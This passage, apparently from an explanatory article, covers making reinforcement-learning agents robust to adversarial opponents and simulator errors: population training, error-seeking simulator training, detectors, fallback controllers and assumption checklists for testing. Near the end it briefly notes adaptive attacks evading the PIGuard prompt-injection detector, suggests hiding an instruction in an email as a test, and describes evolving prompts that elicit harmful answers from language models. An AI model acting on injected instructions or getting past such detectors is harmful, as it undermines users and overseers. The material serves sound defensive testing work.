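In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with a limited view and score by hitting each other with a beam. Ordinary self-play agents trained for 25 million steps, and attackers needed fewer than 15 million on average to start beating them. Attackers needed almost twice as many steps to beat an agent that had trained against a population of 80 opponents, but training that population took about 80 times as much computing power as self-play.

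The protection was also temporary, as attackers that trained for up to 50 million steps eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. The average attacker trained against self-play agents instead got worse after about 20 million steps. This does not necessarily make self-play safer in the long run, since an attacker can save its best version and use that one.

The second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only the defender knows which is the real target. The other player has to work it out by watching the defender. The attack failed in the original game, so Czempin and Gleave added a channel for the players to send each other one of 50 meaningless messages. An ideal player would ignore the messages, but the attack now worked. Training against two opponents largely fixed this weakness, and training against sixteen worked no better. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple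 Push has only a few broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation.

If they are right, the number of opponents an agent needs depends on how many different strategies a game allows, and Go may allow very many. Adding opponents with different random starts is an inefficient way to get variety, because they may all learn much the same thing. Czempin and Gleave propose training opponents to differ from one another as much as possible.

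The choice of which opponents to keep training can matter too. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trained agents against a group of adversaries that disturbed the agents' movements. It reports that these agents did better against newly trained adversaries than agents trained against a single adversary. The method updated only the most damaging adversaries in the group. When the researchers updated all of them, the agent did badly even against the worst adversary from its own training.

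### Training a simulator against a policy that seeks its errors

Designers can also try to make the simulator more accurate. Engineers usually train a learned simulator to predict well on average, but an agent can gain a lot from one rare error if it learns to reach that error again and again. Dann and colleagues therefore choose the simulator M′ that achieves

min over M′ of [ max over π of | V(π, M) − V(π, M′) | ]

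where M is the real system and V is the total reward that policy π earns in each. The inner part finds the policy whose score the simulator misjudges most. Their practical method approximates this in a loop.

1. A second network, the critic, estimates how wrong the simulator is about each action in each state.
2. A policy earns reward for going where the critic estimates large errors.
3. The simulator learns from the real data that this policy collects, and the loop starts again.

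In one demonstration, an agent had to pass through a narrow gap in a wall, where a strong wind blew it sideways. Random exploration collected little data there. The critic identified the gap as a source of errors, the policy collected data from it, and the simulator learned to predict the wind.

On five control tasks, the method reduced prediction errors in the most sensitive situations by 35–55%. On one of them, a pendulum, the average error over all situations rose from 0.055 to 0.076 because the simulator became less accurate in the other situations. Dann and colleagues also trained policies entirely inside the learned simulators for four tasks. These policies came close to the best possible score in the target environment on all four, while those from a conventionally trained simulator failed on three. The target environments were themselves physics simulations, so it is not yet known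 how well the method works on a physical robot.

This method protects an agent from its own optimisation but not from a hostile opponent. Its guarantee also fails if the data doesn't include the states that an exploiting policy would visit, and nobody can collect data on an attack that hasn't happened yet. The method would have nothing to correct in Go, where KataGo's simulator already applied the rules exactly and the ring attack still worked.

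### How accurate a simulator has to be

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a small enough error would make a simulator safe. It calls a simulator exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the wrong order:

V(π, simulator) > V(π′, simulator) but V(π′, reality) > V(π, reality)

The paper proves that such a pair almost always exists. If an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, the only exceptions are when the simulator ranks all policies as reality does or when every policy earns the same. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't rule out such pairs. However, the two policies might differ by a negligible amount, so a pair isn't necessarily a serious problem.

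The paper therefore also works out when large reversals are impossible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the probability that the simulator assigns to any set of next states. No two policies can be in the wrong order by more than ε, in both the simulator and reality, as long as the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H = [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

If we tolerate reversals of up to 1 point and the simulator's probabilities are off by at most 1% (δ = 0.01), then the planning horizon H is 11 steps. To plan about 100 steps ahead, the error has to be about 0.01%.

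These theorems concern one agent and two fixed environments, but we can include an opponent by treating its behaviour as part of the environment. If the real opponent can produce next states that the simulated one never would, δ can be as high as 1, and H falls to 2 steps. An accurate model of past opponents therefore guarantees almost nothing about a very different one, although the agent won't necessarily lose.

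### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Some methods protect the agent while it is in use. A designer can fit a statistical model to the agent's observations or network activations during training, then use it to trigger an alarm when new ones are too improbable under the model. The agent then hands control to a simpler or more cautious controller.

A harmless opponent can set off such an alarm if its behavior is unfamiliar. In the simulated sports, an opponent that moved at random produced activations almost as improbable as the adversary's, though it was harmless in most of the games. Gleave and colleagues didn't test a detector or report a false-alarm rate, but a threshold that caught the adversary would probably have flagged many harmless opponents too.

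Even a low false-alarm rate can produce frequent false alarms. A robot that checks its situation 50 times a second and is wrong once in a thousand checks will raise three false alarms a minute. When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is fairly accurate. If one match in 1,000 involves an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of normal matches, only about 8% of the flagged matches will involve an attack.

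Whether the agent should hand over to the backup at that point depends on how likely an attack is and how many points the agent could lose. Suppose the normal policy scores 10 points in an ordinary match and 0 under attack, while the backup scores 6 either way. Handing over is then worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 40%. If the normal policy would instead lose 100 points under attack, the threshold drops to about 4%. When the chance of an attack is between these thresholds, the agent should ignore the alarm in the first case and hand over in the second.

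An attacker can also learn to evade a detector. Adaptive attacks got past PIGuard, a detector for language-model agents, 28% of the time, although it had stopped every fixed attack. An agent's own confidence is no better as a warning, since KataGo's confidence usually stayed high until just before it lost its ring of stones.

### Handing over and updating

The backup controller must be able to take over from a bad position and shouldn't share the main policy's weaknesses. A simpler design can also be vulnerable, since Shi and colleagues' attack also worked on a walking controller with no neural network. But separate balance controllers made falls much rarer in the simulated boxing matches.

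A backup can also give attackers what they want, as when robotaxis stopped for the protesters with traffic cones. If someone might want to block an agent, it needs a backup that can get it moving again, such as a remote operator.

Updating the agent after an attack makes it harder for opponents to repeat a trick, as one team did against OpenAI Five. But an update based only on the latest attack can create a new weakness, as happened when the matching-pennies agent learned to play tails against every opponent.

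Learning during use has a similar problem. In Grand-Clément's example, an agent that counted its successes would soon discover which action worked better, as long as p stayed the same. An opponent who controlled p could wait for the agent to settle on one action and then make that action fail.

Developers can also make attacks harder to find. Czempin and Gleave suggest limiting how many times an outsider can run the agent, since their attackers needed millions of steps. This works for an agent on a company's server, but not for one like KataGo that anyone can download.

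### Writing down the assumptions before deployment

A tester could begin by listing what the simulator always does. Gu and colleagues' categories are a useful checklist: what the agent observes, what earns reward, what happens to its actions, and how the surroundings behave. The habits of other players need a category of their own. For each assumption, the tester should write down who could break it, by how much, and what damage to expect. Some entries might look like this:

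| Assumption | Who could break it | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents bet only listed amounts | Any player | Bet halfway between two listed amounts |
| Few hopeless stones remain when a Go game ends | Any player | Place stones at random |
| Pushes come only from the front or back | A bystander | Push steadily from each side |
| Tools return trustworthy data | Anyone who can email the user | Hide an instruction in an email |

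A tester can start with simple scripts that break one assumption, and compare them with random behaviour that is equally unfamiliar to the agent to see whether that particular violation matters. If a script does no harm, the tester can train an attacker that is allowed to break only that assumption. The tester should train several attackers with different starting points and scoring, because one failed attacker proves little, as Shi and colleagues found when they changed their attacker's scoring.

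Testing assumptions one at a time isn't enough, since the ANYmal robot withstood each kind of disturbance alone but not two together. A list of 20 assumptions has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so the tester needs a search that can cover many combinations. MADRID kept the worst football positions for each part of the pitch. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) extends this idea to language models, with a search that evolves prompts and keeps a varied collection of those that produce harmful answers. Samvelyan reports that this search has helped to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

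This procedure would miss assumptions that nobody thought to write down. It could also miss weaknesses that the list describes too generally. For example, "some shapes are rare in self-play" is true of KataGo, but it doesn't identify rings as a weakness. An attacker may also need far longer than the test allows, because an attack can stall for a long time before it improves, as the first ring attack did.

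The tester's own program is also a simulator with assumptions. If it leaves out the same move as the training simulator, the tester can't use it to find an attack that relies on that move. The program can also produce attacks that wouldn't work in reality, as when Tseng and colleagues' Go attacker learned to drag games out to the simulator's move limit.
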